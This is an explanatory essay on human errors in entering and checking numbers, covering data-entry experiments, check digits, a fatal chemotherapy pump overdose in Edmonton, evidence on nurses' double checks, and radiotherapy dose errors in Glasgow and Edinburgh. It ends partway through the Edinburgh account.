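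Leveson treats the Milstar loss as a possible exception among her five cases, because it came from "a typo in a software load tape" rather than from wrong requirements. She recommends special controls for critical data, which could include an automatic comparison. Someone would still have had to identify the constants as critical and take responsibility for running the comparison.

The typing error could also have been harmless if Lockheed Martin had removed the filter. The satellite's manufacturer had asked for it early in the design of the first Milstar, then found it unnecessary and told Lockheed Martin, which kept it on every flight for consistency. Changing software that works carries its own risk, but keeping the filter required engineers to prepare and check five constants for a function the satellite did not need.

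## Experiments on typing and checking numbers

The wrong weight on flight 407 and the wrong constant on the Centaur's flight tape both began as typing errors. Accident reports rarely include errors that people correct in time. To measure how often people make errors and how often checks catch them, researchers have therefore given volunteers numbers to copy and compared the copies with the originals.

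### Double entry and checking by eye

In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of entering data. One group typed the data once, another typed them and checked them by eye, and the last used double entry. After training in their method, each student entered 30 data sheets containing six types of data.

The students who checked by eye made 2,958 per cent more errors than those who used double entry, or about 31 times as many. They did not do significantly better than the students who typed the data once without checking it.

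The errors also affected statistics calculated from the data, such as coefficient alpha, which measures how consistently the questions in a test measure the same thing and usually lies between 0 and 1. Of the students who checked by eye, 66 per cent produced a wrong alpha, and some of these values were wrong by more than 0.40. A single error could reduce a moderate correlation to zero. Such statistics depend on squared distances from the average, so a score of 5 typed as 55 can outweigh all the others.

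In a later experiment, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*) entered 20 data sheets with deliberate errors and asked 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors. The students used double entry, checked by eye, read the data aloud alone, or read it aloud with a partner. Double entry was again the most accurate by a wide margin. Students who read aloud alone were often substantially more accurate than those who worked with a partner, so a second person did not in itself help much.

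The double-entry students still left some errors, all of which arose when they corrected mismatches. They made the two entries match each other instead of the data sheet, and sometimes introduced new errors. The Boeing 747 crew at Sydney in 2008 made a similar mistake when they changed a correct speed to match a wrong one. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a different person resolve the mismatches.

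### Why people miss errors on the screen

People often don't look at what they have typed. Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues tracked the eyes of 22 people as they copied numbers such as 97.96 (*The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior*, 2015). Each person entered 90 numbers on an ordinary number pad and 90 with "chevron" keys, which raise or lower the displayed number in steps. For two-thirds of the numbers, they also had to keep a game of Tetris going.

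The participants got 1.36 per cent of the numbers wrong with the number pad and 1.41 per cent wrong with the chevrons, which was not a significant difference. In 75 per cent of trials, they confirmed the number without a final look at it. They compared it with the original in 21 per cent, and looked only at their own entry in the other 4 per cent. They skipped the final look in 68 per cent of trials without Tetris and in between 78 and 79 per cent with it.

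An unfamiliar interface might make people look more carefully. Oladimeji, Thimbleby and Cox (2011) planted errors on a simulated pump's display and found that people noticed more of them when using chevrons. However, Wiseman, in *Designing for Numerical Transcription Typing*, did not find this advantage when people made their own errors on a prototype pump. Chevrons were also slower, taking about 25 seconds per number in the eye-tracking study, compared with 5 on the number pad. Another option is to lock the screen briefly before the user can continue. Gould, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Now Check Your Input*, found that brief lockouts encouraged checking, but longer ones encouraged people to switch tasks.

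### A third number that checks the other two

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate, offers a way to check entries without relying on the user's eyes. Three values describe each infusion, and any two determine the third:

```
volume = rate × time
```

Pumps often ask for only two of these values. Wiseman realised that the third could act as a checksum and designed an experiment to test the idea. Sarah O'Carroll, a master's student, ran the experiment, and Wiseman and her colleagues published the results in 2013.

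The 24 participants had no experience with medical devices. They copied prescriptions made up of values from real hospital pump logs. On one interface, they typed two numbers, and the computer calculated the third and asked whether it matched the prescription. On the other, they typed all three and the computer made the comparison. Each person entered 120 prescriptions on each interface, with instructions to work either quickly or accurately.

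Suppose a prescription is for 100 millilitres at 50 millilitres per hour for 2 hours, and the user types the rate as 500. The two-number interface calculates a time of 0.2 hours, and the user has to notice that this differs from the prescribed 2 hours. The three-number interface multiplies 500 by 2, gets 1,000 instead of 100 and rejects the entry.

Participants caught only 36.18 per cent of the errors when they compared the numbers themselves, but the check caught every error when they typed the third number and the computer compared it. The two-number interface had displayed the information they needed, so the main weakness was the human comparison. The pilots of flight 407 likewise accepted two green dot speeds that differed by 40 knots.

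The three-number check can miss two errors that cancel out. For example, if the user types both the rate and the volume ten times too high, the equation still holds. A wrong prescription also passes if its three numbers are consistent. The ATSB's proposal to compare an aircraft's take-off weight with the sum of its parts has the same strengths and limits.

### Check digits and the Luhn rule

Most values do not come with two others from which they can be calculated, but an organisation can attach a check digit when it issues a number. Payment cards use the Luhn rule. Starting with the last digit and moving left, the rule doubles every other digit and adds together the two digits of any result above 9. The check digit brings the sum of these results and the undoubled digits to a multiple of 10. This example uses the digits of the intended and mistyped weights from flight 407.

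```
3629:   9 → 18 → 1 + 8 = 9
        2 → 2
        6 → 12 → 1 + 2 = 3
        3 → 3
        Total: 9 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 17      Check digit: 3

2629:   Total: 9 + 2 + 3 + 2 = 16      Check digit: 4
```

The full number for the correct weight is 36293. If someone types 26293, the total including the check digit is 19, which is not a multiple of 10, so the computer rejects it. The rule catches every single-digit error. The doubling step turns the digits 0 to 9 into ten different values between 0 and 9, so changing one digit always changes the total by 1 to 9.

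The rule misses several other errors:

- Neighbouring 0 and 9 swapped: 09 and 90 both add 9 to the total.
- Digits swapped two places apart: 3629 and 2639 have the same check digit, because the 2 and the 3 are both in positions that the rule does not double.
- Certain repeated digits: 22 typed as 55, 33 as 66 or 44 as 77, and the reverse.
- Misplaced decimal point: 362.9 and 36.29 contain the same digits in the same order.

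Misplaced decimal points matter most for doses and engineering constants. The Centaur's filter constant would have had a check digit of 0 whether the engineer typed -1.992476 or -0.1992476, because a leading zero adds nothing to the total. A check-digit rule for such numbers would have to include the position of the decimal point.

A check digit cannot detect a value that was wrong at the source, because it is calculated only from that value's digits. If a clerk measures or writes down 2629 by mistake and then adds the check digit, the result, 26294, passes every later check-digit test. On flight 407, no document gave the intended weight with a check digit, so the laptop could only have calculated one from the wrong entry.

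### Tenfold errors and malformed numbers

Some devices make decimal point errors more likely. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) describes a nurse who programmed an infusion pump for 68 millilitres per hour instead of 6.8. The patient died the next day. Investigators found that the decimal point key needed more force than the digit keys and gave no feedback, so a user could easily think they had entered a decimal point when the pump had not registered it.

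Other devices accept a malformed number and assign it a value that may not be the intended one. Thimbleby and Cairns entered the same sequence, 1.2.3 according to Wiseman, into a range of devices and programs.

| Device or program | Value used | How it treated the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Graseby 3400 infusion pump | 1.3 | The second decimal point cleared the decimal part |
| Graseby 500 infusion pump | 1.2 | Ignored everything after the first decimal digit |
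| Xeloda kidney function calculator | 123 | Ignored both decimal points |
| Casio pocket calculator | 1.23 | Ignored the second decimal point |
| Microsoft Word | 1.5 | Added 1.2 and 0.3 |
| Microsoft Excel | 0 | Stored the entry as text, which a sum may count as zero |

Even a correct sequence of keys can produce a wrong value. The Baxter Colleague pump did not accept a decimal point in numbers above 100, so a user who typed 100.5 got 1,005. The Graseby 3400 silently reset the entry if the user took more than about four seconds, which could turn 1.90 into 9.00. Device logs may not reveal these faults because they usually record the value the device used instead of the keys the user pressed.

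Thimbleby and Cairns built an interface that checks the number after every key press. If the number can no longer become valid, as after a second decimal point, the device beeps and prompts the user to correct it. If the number is incomplete, such as "0.", the user has to finish it before confirming. The display starts blank because a zero could be either a default or something the user has typed.

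They estimated the benefit by simulation, without human participants, because real errors are too rare to measure easily. A program entered numbers from 0.01 to 99.99, with a chance at each step of hitting a wrong key or ending the entry too soon. It counted how often the final value was at least ten times too large or too small. The interface blocks incomplete numbers, such as "0." from a user who means 0.5, but it accepts "1" from a user who means 12.5 because "1" is a valid number.

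Blocking malformed numbers roughly halved the tenfold errors. The benefit depended mainly on which mistakes people made, and the overall rate of wrong key presses made little difference. Blocking stopped about a third of the tenfold errors if people ended an entry too soon half as often as they hit a wrong digit or decimal point, and slightly more than half if they did so ten times as often.

The first results surprised Thimbleby and Cairns, so they repeated the analysis with two other methods. Thimbleby wrote two of the programs and Cairns wrote the third independently, and all three gave similar results. This was a good test of the programming, but it would not reveal a wrong assumption about how people make slips, because all three programs would share it. The simulation also could not show how users would respond to a warning. Thimbleby and Cairns acknowledge that people might become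 careless if they expect the device to catch their errors, or might add digits until it accepts the number.

Blocking would not have stopped the errors on flight 407 or the Centaur, since 262.9 and -0.1992476 are both properly formed numbers.

### Trained staff and the cost in time

The volunteers in these experiments had little to lose by making an error, and most had little experience of the work. Trained staff may be more careful, but Thimbleby and Cairns point out that skilled users pay less attention to the display, because they have learned what to expect.

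Error rates can vary widely between working research sites. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives the results of double entry at four sites, each of which entered more than a million values. Before correction, 2.12 per cent of the values at Dioro had errors, more than 140 times the rate of 0.015 per cent at Gambissara. Even at Gambissara, nearly 8 per cent of patients' records contained at least one error, because each record had about 900 values. The reported error rate fell to zero at every site after correction, but this covers only the errors that double entry had exposed. If both typists misread a figure in the same way, the error would remain.

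Practice can also affect the error rate. In a vaccine trial in the Philippines, two people entered each child's forms independently. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that error rates took six to seven months to stabilise and varied considerably between types of form. A laboratory figure such as 1.4 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the rate at a particular workplace.

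Double entry seems to outperform other checks whatever the typist's skill. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug for intestinal worms, cites earlier evidence for this. In those trials, double entry reduced errors but had little effect on the estimated infection rates or the drug's measured efficacy. A few wrong entries can leave an average over many patients almost unchanged, but a pump or a flight computer uses a single value directly.

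*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* describes blind control of data entry as an avoidable cost and favours electronic filters that flag suspicious answers, a kind of reasonableness check. The age filter found 11 real mistakes in 416 questionnaires, while random checks found 1 in 800. The filter for age at marriage produced many false alarms and had no significant advantage.

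Studies disagree about whether double entry is slower than other checks. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015) lists three earlier studies that found it slower and one that found it faster. Barchard and colleagues found in 2019 that reading the data aloud alone was faster than double entry, and they say many researchers avoid double entry because it is substantially slower. In the eye-tracking study, participants took about 5 seconds to type a number of up to four digits on the number pad. At that speed, retyping one drug dose would take a few seconds, but retyping a million such entries would take nearly 1,400 hours.

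## A chemotherapy pump and the nurses' double check

On 31 July 2006, a 43-year-old woman being treated for cancer in Edmonton, Alberta, received a four-day dose of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil in about four hours. A nurse had set the portable infusion pump to 28.8 millilitres per hour instead of 1.2, and a second nurse had checked and confirmed the setting. The patient died on 22 August.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada (ISMP Canada), an independent non-profit, investigated the death. Its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) does not name the hospital, but Medical News Today identified it as the Cross Cancer Institute. The woman had advanced cancer behind the nose, and her doctors expected the treatment to help. She had also received cisplatin, another toxic drug, that day. Doctors had no antidote for the overdose.

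### The missing division by 24

The doctor's order gave a total dose of 5,250 milligrams over four days, but the pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour. To convert the dose to a rate, the nurse had to use the concentration of the drug in the bag, 45.57 milligrams per millilitre.

```
Daily dose:      5,250 mg ÷ 4 = 1,312.5 mg per day
Daily volume:    1,312.5 ÷ 45.57 = 28.8 mL per day
Hourly rate:     28.8 ÷ 24 = 1.2 mL per hour
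```

The nurse stopped after the second line and entered 28.8 as the hourly rate. The 115.2-millilitre dose would last 96 hours at the correct rate but only four hours at 28.8 millilitres per hour.

The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion. A rate of 28.8 millilitres per hour did not look strange, because other infusions in the clinic ran at similar rates. The nurse also had another patient to care for and four more to disconnect. ISMP Canada points out that a rough estimate would have exposed the error, since a bag of about 130 millilitres empties in a little over four hours at about 30 millilitres per hour.

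### The label and the second nurse

The label on the bag gave the correct rate in two forms. It prominently displayed the rate per 24 hours, 28.8 millilitres, followed by the hourly rate, 1.2 millilitres, in brackets. The nurse saw that the calculated figure matched a number on the label and took this as confirmation. The pharmacy staff were unfamiliar with the pump, and the label's layout did not follow the order in which nurses had to enter the settings.

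The nurse then asked for a "chemo check". A colleague came over on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, and did the calculation in their head and on a scrap of paper. Like the nurse, the colleague left out the division by 24, then confirmed the setting and locked the pump.

ISMP Canada concluded that this check was not truly independent. The first nurse had already programmed the pump, so the second had a figure to confirm. Dividing 1,312.5 by 45.57 without a calculator is hard, and a checker who knows the expected answer may stop as soon as a rough calculation comes close to it. Even if the second nurse had worked alone from the order and the label, that might not have prevented the error, because the label would still have shown a matching figure of 28.8.

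Both nurses signed the medication record, which listed the correct total dose of 5,250 milligrams but not the rate. The wrong rate appeared only on the pump, so their signatures did not cover it.

A second calculation had already caught another mistake in the same order. A pharmacist had miscalculated the volume of fluorouracil to put in the bag, and a technician noticed that the pharmacy's computer gave a different volume.

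### The same pump in other hands

In November 2006, ISMP Canada tested the same model of pump, with a similar label, on nurses at a clinic in Ontario. They had experience of chemotherapy pumps but had not used this one. Five run-throughs reached the programming stage, and the nurses made wrong entries in three of them:

- One nurse typed 28.8 as milligrams per hour, noticed the mistake and changed it to 54.6, the correct figure in that unit.
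- Another tried to enter 1.2 as milligrams per hour, but the pump rejected it because its minimum was 5.
- A third set the pump to 28.8 millilitres per hour, the same error as in Edmonton.

When an assistant playing the checking nurse asked the third nurse to confirm the rate, the nurse did. The assessor then asked her whether 28.8 millilitres per hour made sense for about 130 millilitres over four days, and she said yes. Five run-throughs are too few to estimate an error rate, and the nurses had no instructions for the pump. But the test makes it hard to blame the Edmonton error on one unusually careless person.

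After the death, the hospital removed the 24-hour rate from its labels and added a brightly coloured label with the pump settings. When an ISMP Canada observer later watched two nurses set up and check a pump, neither seemed to read the coloured label. The hospital also began keeping patients for an hour after the infusion started so that another nurse could check the pump, but at 28.8 millilitres per hour, a quarter of the dose would have gone in by then.

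ISMP Canada found seven similar overdoses of fluorouracil, all fatal. In one, staff had set a pump to 83.3 millilitres per hour instead of 83.3 milligrams per hour. An eighth patient, who was being given cisplatin, survived after staff set a pump to 48 millilitres per hour instead of 2, again 24 times too fast. That patient had received only a third of the dose.

### What nurses do when they double-check

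Many hospitals require two nurses to verify high-risk drugs before giving them, and some require it for every drug. In 2016, researchers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The hospital's policy required an independent check for most drugs and explained in detail how to do one.

The policy applied to 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check on 36 of them (1.0 per cent) and a primed check on 3,296 (92.5 per cent). They did an incomplete check or none on the other 231 (6.5 per cent).

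A reviewer then compared the children's charts with what the observers had seen, without knowing which doses the nurses had double-checked. The reviewer counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing. There were 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses.

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds ratio was 0.89. An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely with a double check. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.21, so the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of an error to a rise of about a fifth. The result is essentially about primed checks, because only 36 checks were independent, too few for the researchers to tell whether independence would have made a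 difference.

The observers also timed 803 of the checks. Each took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, with checks of intravenous drugs averaging 7.9 minutes and others 5.5. These times exclude finding a colleague and the first nurse's own time. The researchers estimated that the required checks took up 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital, costing about A$2.7 million a year.

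Nurses elsewhere have also skipped parts of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation published in December 2025, the median participant completed one of the seven items in a double check, and fewer than half of participants checked the dosage. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles.

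### How comparisons can mislead

Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses in Sydney, and nurses chose to do it for 416. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 when nurses worked alone. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95), which suggests a modest benefit. Combining these 1,577 doses with those that required double-checking gives a very different impression.

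| Doses | Errors per 100 with a double check | Errors per 100 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Check required | 72 | 71 |
| Check optional | 29 | 37 |
| Both together | 67 | 43 |

In the bottom row, double-checking seems to increase errors by more than half, even though neither row above shows a meaningful increase. This is because the hospital required checks for the drugs most prone to error, which made up 89 per cent of the double-checked doses but only 17 per cent of the others.

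Separating the two sets removes this distortion but may leave others. Nurses who chose to double-check were less likely to be multitasking, so they might have made fewer errors anyway. They may also have asked for help when they were unsure of a dose, which would make the checks look less useful than they were. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and other recorded factors, but they did not measure how unsure a nurse was about a particular dose.

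A 2026 survey of 89 Italian newborn units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. Units that did no double checks had 1.65 times the odds, which was not a significant difference. These results are weak evidence for checking every drug, because they would also suggest that checking some drugs is worse than checking none, which is unlikely. The survey did not adjust this comparison for other differences between units, such as their size or their staff's willingness to report errors.

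### Trials of double checking

Researchers can avoid many of these distortions by randomly assigning nurses or wards to different methods. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies published up to October 2018, only three of which were randomised trials. They found insufficient evidence that double checks led to fewer errors than single checks. None of the studies measured harm to patients, and only three reported whether they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

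The largest trial, from 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with a single check and 2.12 with a double check, or one fewer error in about every 1,160 doses. In Sydney, a check took 5.5 minutes for drugs not given into a vein. At that rate, preventing one error would take more than 100 hours of a second nurse's time. According to *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, the researchers who ran the trial questioned whether such a small effect mattered clinically. They also relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which usually miss many errors.

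The second trial, from 2016, covered 5,238 insulin injections. Double-checking initially appeared to reduce the odds of an error by 28 per cent, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for repeated injections by the same nurses. The comparison was also biased against single checks, because nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, whereas researchers looked for the other group's errors in medical records.

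The third trial was a simulation, so the researchers planted the errors and knew exactly what the nurses should find. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Of the pairs using a single check, 91 per cent missed a wrong dose, compared with 67 per cent of those using a double check. All the double-check pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 per cent of the single-check pairs. However, the double-check pairs were giving insulin and the single-check pairs a sedative, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the policy.

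Other simulations have been less encouraging. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could have stopped before the simulated patient received the drug, but none was stopped. In 14 cases, the nurses had gone over the incorrect step together without noticing the mistake.

*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection? (2026)*, a randomised simulation trial from March 2026, reports that independent checks helped experienced nurses find more errors but did not help nurses early in their careers. Each set of drugs took about five minutes longer than with a single check. The researchers point to "social loafing", the tendency to put less effort into a task when someone else shares it. If they are right, hiding the first answer is not enough, because each nurse may still rely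 on the other to be careful.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, a Hospital + Healthcare article by the 2026 trial's researchers, argues that hospitals should stop making double checks compulsory. It cites an evaluation of removing compulsory checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase among the 4,417 children studied over 40 months.

This is useful evidence about common errors, but weak evidence about overdoses as rare as the one in Edmonton. Even if none of 4,417 patients has a fatal overdose, the true risk could be as high as about 1 in 1,500, at 95 per cent confidence. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that double checks might prevent rare catastrophes that studies of this kind miss.

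### The case for selective checks and the 95 per cent figure

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), ISMP Canada's American counterpart, argues for keeping double checks but using fewer of them. Its *Independent Double Checks* recommends them only for selected high-risk drugs and tasks, and says they must be independent. Nurses often lack the time to check properly, so ISMP expects a few well-placed checks to work better than many hurried ones.

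ISMP supports its case with studies in which independent checks detected "up to 95% of errors". It calculates that a check this effective would reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The 95 per cent figure comes from two studies of pharmacy work. In the 1998 study, a second check caught 95 per cent of dispensing errors. In the 2001 study, researchers planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and checkers found 95 per cent of them.

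Neither study tested a nurse checking a pump beside a patient. ISMP's table gives much lower detection rates for some other settings. A second person detected 58 per cent of drug errors during anaesthesia. When researchers gave nurses a drug for the wrong patient, the checking nurse noticed 15 per cent of the time with a general checklist and 80 per cent with one that specified which patient details to compare. The table also includes the 33 per cent detection rate for wrong doses from Douglass and colleagues. At that rate, a check would reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 6.7 per cent, rather than to 0.5 per cent.

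The best argument for selective checks is that a hospital has a limited number of nursing hours, and a missed error does far more harm with some drugs than with others. This argument does not depend on the 95 per cent figure. ISMP also asks hospitals to decide exactly what each check should catch, which would have helped in Edmonton, where the nurses signed for the dose but not the rate. Still, there is little direct evidence for the policy. The insulin trial limited double checks to one high-risk drug and found no clear benefit, although it did not establish whether the checks were independent.

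ISMP expects a second person to catch random slips, such as a miscalculated dose, because two people rarely make the same slip. It is less confident about shared errors, such as those caused by a confusing label. The Edmonton error involved both, since the first nurse missed a step and the label then made the result look right.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies were scarce, but disagreed about what hospitals should do in the meantime. The evidence gives little support for compulsory checks on every drug, especially when the first nurse tells the second what to expect, but it does not show that a careful independent check of a dangerous pump setting is useless.

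### Barcodes and pump limits

ISMP recommends that nurses confirm the drug, dose and patient by barcode scanning rather than a manual double check. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and a computer compares them with the order. In a study of 12 rural American hospitals, 4 of 12 errors reached patients where nurses used barcodes, 9 of 10 where they used double checks, and 16 of 23 where they used single checks. These numbers are small, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

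Scanning would not have prevented the Edmonton overdose. The bag contained the right drug in the right amount for the right patient, so the codes would have matched. Scanning also cannot detect that a pharmacist has put the wrong amount of a drug in a correctly labelled bag. ISMP therefore suggests keeping independent checks for pump settings and for tubes that nurses might connect to the wrong place.

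"Smart" pumps run a reasonableness check on their settings, using a stored library of drugs with a permitted dose range for each. A nurse can override a soft limit after a warning, but a hard limit prevents the pump from starting. The Edmonton pump had no such library. At 28.8 millilitres per hour, it delivered about 1,312 milligrams of fluorouracil an hour, when the order required about 55. A hard limit between those two doses would have prevented the pump from starting at that setting.

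Soft limits give weaker protection because staff often ignore or override the warnings. Even a hard limit can miss errors inside the permitted range. Suppose a hospital sets its limit at 150 milligrams per hour to allow for different treatments. A nurse who spreads the Edmonton dose over two days instead of four would enter 2.4 millilitres per hour, or about 109 milligrams per hour, and the pump would accept it.

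An overdose can also pass the limit check if the concentration is wrong. If a nurse enters the correct dose of 54.7 milligrams per hour but types the concentration as 4.557 milligrams per millilitre instead of 45.57, the pump calculates a rate of 12 millilitres per hour. It displays a safe dose while delivering ten times as much. The limits are also configuration data, and a wrong entry in the library affects every pump that uses it.

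ISMP Canada also suggested using pumps that run at a fixed or limited rate, so that a nurse cannot enter a dangerous rate. Staff can still choose the wrong pump. In February 2000, a patient died after staff put fluorouracil in a pump that ran at 175 millilitres per hour instead of 2. Problems with portable pumps have continued, and ISMP Canada (2021) began a new analysis after receiving several reports of severe harm or death.

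ISMP Canada also proposed that the pump calculate and display how long the infusion would last. In Edmonton, it would have shown about four hours. The nurse would still have had to notice that this was too short, so a safer design would use Wiseman's three-number check, in which the computer compares the numbers. That check would not detect a wrong amount of drug in the bag, because the same volume would still run for the same time.

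## Radiotherapy and the second dose calculation

The second nurse in Edmonton had to repeat the pump calculation without a calculator. Radiotherapy departments, by contrast, normally plan for a second calculation of the dose before treatment, often with a separate computer program. But in Glasgow in 2006, a checker did not notice that staff had applied a dose scaling twice. In Edinburgh in 2015, the second program exposed an error, but staff then changed its inputs so that its result agreed with the wrong answer.

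### From a prescription to monitor units

Most radiotherapy uses X-ray beams from a machine called a linear accelerator. The doctor prescribes a dose in grays (Gy), a measure of the energy that tissue absorbs, and divides it into daily treatments called fractions. A centigray (cGy) is a hundredth of a gray.

The accelerator cannot measure the dose inside the patient. Its operators set a number of monitor units, which are readings from a radiation monitor in the machine, and the beam stops when the reading reaches that number. The dose from one monitor unit depends on the machine, the size of the beam, the distance to the patient and the depth of the tumour. For a simple beam, the calculation is

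```
Monitor units = dose at tumour / (dose at skin per unit × fraction reaching tumour)
```

In the Edinburgh case, one monitor unit gave 0.983 cGy at the skin, and 82.6 per cent of that reached the treatment point, 5.5 centimetres deep. A dose of 200 cGy from one beam therefore needed 200 ÷ (0.983 × 0.826), or 246 monitor units. If someone enters 493 instead, the machine will deliver twice the intended dose even though it is working correctly.

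### The Glasgow overdose

In January 2006, the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow treated Lisa Norris, aged 15, for a rare brain tumour. Her prescription was 35 Gy to the brain and spine in 20 fractions of 1.75 Gy, followed by 19.8 Gy to the site of the tumour. Her head received 2.92 Gy per fraction for 19 fractions, a total of about 55.5 Gy.

In *Preventing Accidental Exposures from New External Beam Radiation Therapy Technologies*, a draft report for the International Commission on Radiological Protection, Ortiz, Cosset and colleagues (2009) traced the error to a change of procedure. Under the centre's old procedure, the planning computer calculated the monitor units for 1 Gy, and staff multiplied them by the dose per fraction. After an upgrade in May 2005, the computer calculated the units for the full dose and transferred them electronically. Treatment of the whole brain and spine, which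 the centre gave only about six times a year, still followed the old procedure.

A junior planner had the computer calculate the units for the full dose, as in the new procedure, and copied the result onto the form for the old procedure. A colleague then multiplied the result by the dose per fraction, as the old procedure required.

```
Intended:   units for 1 Gy    × 1.75 = units for 1.75 Gy
Actual:     units for 1.67 Gy × 1.75 = units for 2.92 Gy
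```

Applying the scaling twice would have produced an overdose of 75 per cent, but the planner had also used the wrong number of fractions, which reduced it to 67 per cent. The figures fit a count of 21 fractions instead of 20, since 35 ÷ 21 is 1.67. According to the Science 2.0 blog post *Glasgow radiotherapy accident, 2006*, the entry on the form was 91 monitor units instead of 54, and the resulting setting was 159 instead of 94.5.

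The centre had several defences against such an error. It graded planners and plans in five categories so that experienced staff would handle the hardest work but, against its own rules, it gave this complex plan to a junior planner. A senior colleague was available to supervise, but seems to have waited for questions. The junior planner asked none, apparently unaware of some of the plan's complexities. The colleague who did the multiplication followed the procedure correctly, but the number they were given was already wrong.

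A more senior planner then checked the calculations and missed both mistakes. Ortiz and colleagues do not say whether this planner recalculated from the prescription or followed the figures on the form. Holmberg (2007), in *Accident prevention in radiotherapy*, saw indications that "a truly independent calculation check" might have prevented the accident. By the blog's figures, recalculating from 1.75 Gy would have given about 95 monitor units, far below the plan's 159.

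A checker discovered the error when the same planner repeated it on another patient's plan. A similar check had missed it on the earlier plan. Understaffing may have contributed, because radiotherapy physics departments in Scotland had less than 60 per cent of the recommended staff at the time.

Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose* reported that the official inquiry identified "a single erroneous entry" in the paperwork as the principal cause. Lisa Norris died in October 2006, aged 16. The inspector who led the inquiry later wrote in the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016) that Norris had died of her tumour.

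Another British hospital had for about nine years corrected twice for the patient's distance from the radiation source. Its planning computer already made the correction, but staff did not know this and made it again by hand. Holmberg cites a clinical report on 1,045 patients who received too little radiation. A colleague repeating the hospital's usual method would have made the same error.

### The steps of a second calculation

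The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), a professional body, has issued guidance on second calculations through two of its task groups. Task Group 114 reported in 2011 on simpler treatments, in which each beam has a fixed shape. Task Group 219 dealt with intensity-modulated treatments, in which the machine varies the strength of the radiation across the beam. For a simple treatment, the check runs as follows:

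1. A physicist or planner chooses a point in the treated area and gives a second program, or a colleague working by hand, the details of each beam. These include the planned dose at the point, its depth, the size of the beam and the distance from the radiation source to the skin.
2. The program uses its own stored measurements of the machine's output to calculate the monitor units for each beam.
3. It compares them with the units in the plan and gives the difference as a percentage.
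4. If the difference is within the agreed tolerance, or "action level", the plan can go forward.
5. If it is larger, the physicist looks for the cause before treatment, such as a wrong input or a feature of the patient that one program handles poorly.

Task Group 114 does not expect the two results to match exactly, because the second program often uses a simpler model of the patient. Its suggested action levels run from about 2 per cent for simple beams to about 5 per cent for harder cases, such as beams that pass through lung. Each department sets its own limits.

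Experienced staff could once check most treatments with a few sums, but Ortiz and colleagues point out that this is no longer possible with intensity-modulated ones. AAPM (2021) therefore reviewed the methods that different programs use to verify such plans and recommended how to put them into clinical use. Radformation's *What is a Medical Physicist?*, a software vendor's blog post, notes that the task group strongly advised against substituting the second dose calculation for other quality checks on each patient's plan.

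### The Edinburgh overdose

In September 2015, a patient at the Edinburgh Cancer Centre was to receive 20 Gy to the neck in five fractions, to relieve pain from a collapsed vertebra. Each 4 Gy fraction was to be delivered half from each side. The patient received 40 Gy, which carried a significant possibility of serious harm.

Because there were two beams, the centre's written procedure required planners to double the percentage of radiation that reached the treatment point and divide the total dose by the result. The first radiographer forgot to double the percentage.

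```
Correct:   2,000 cGy / 1.652 / 0.983 / 5 fractions = 246 units per beam
Actual:    2,000 cGy / 0.826 / 0.983 / 5 fractions = 493 units per beam
```

A second radiographer took the figures from the prescription sheet and repeated the calculation at a different desk, without discussing it. This check was independent but produced the same wrong result. The Scottish Government inquiry attributed the shared error to the method. Both radiographers had used it only a handful of times in four years, and it was easy to confuse with the more common single-beam treatment, which needed no doubling. Neither looked up the written procedure, because both thought the calculation was simple.

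The two radiographers could have divided the dose between the beams first and used 1,000 cGy for each side. Both said they would have been less likely to make the mistake that way. The inquiry recommended that the second calculation use a different method from the first. It could not examine the second radiographer's working, because staff at the centre normally did this calculation on a loose sheet of paper and threw it away.

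The next check used RadCalc, a commercial program that calculated the monitor units from the prescription. The result had to agree with the manual calculation to within 2.5 per cent, but the two differed by about 100 per cent, a strong clue that someone had failed to divide the dose between two beams.

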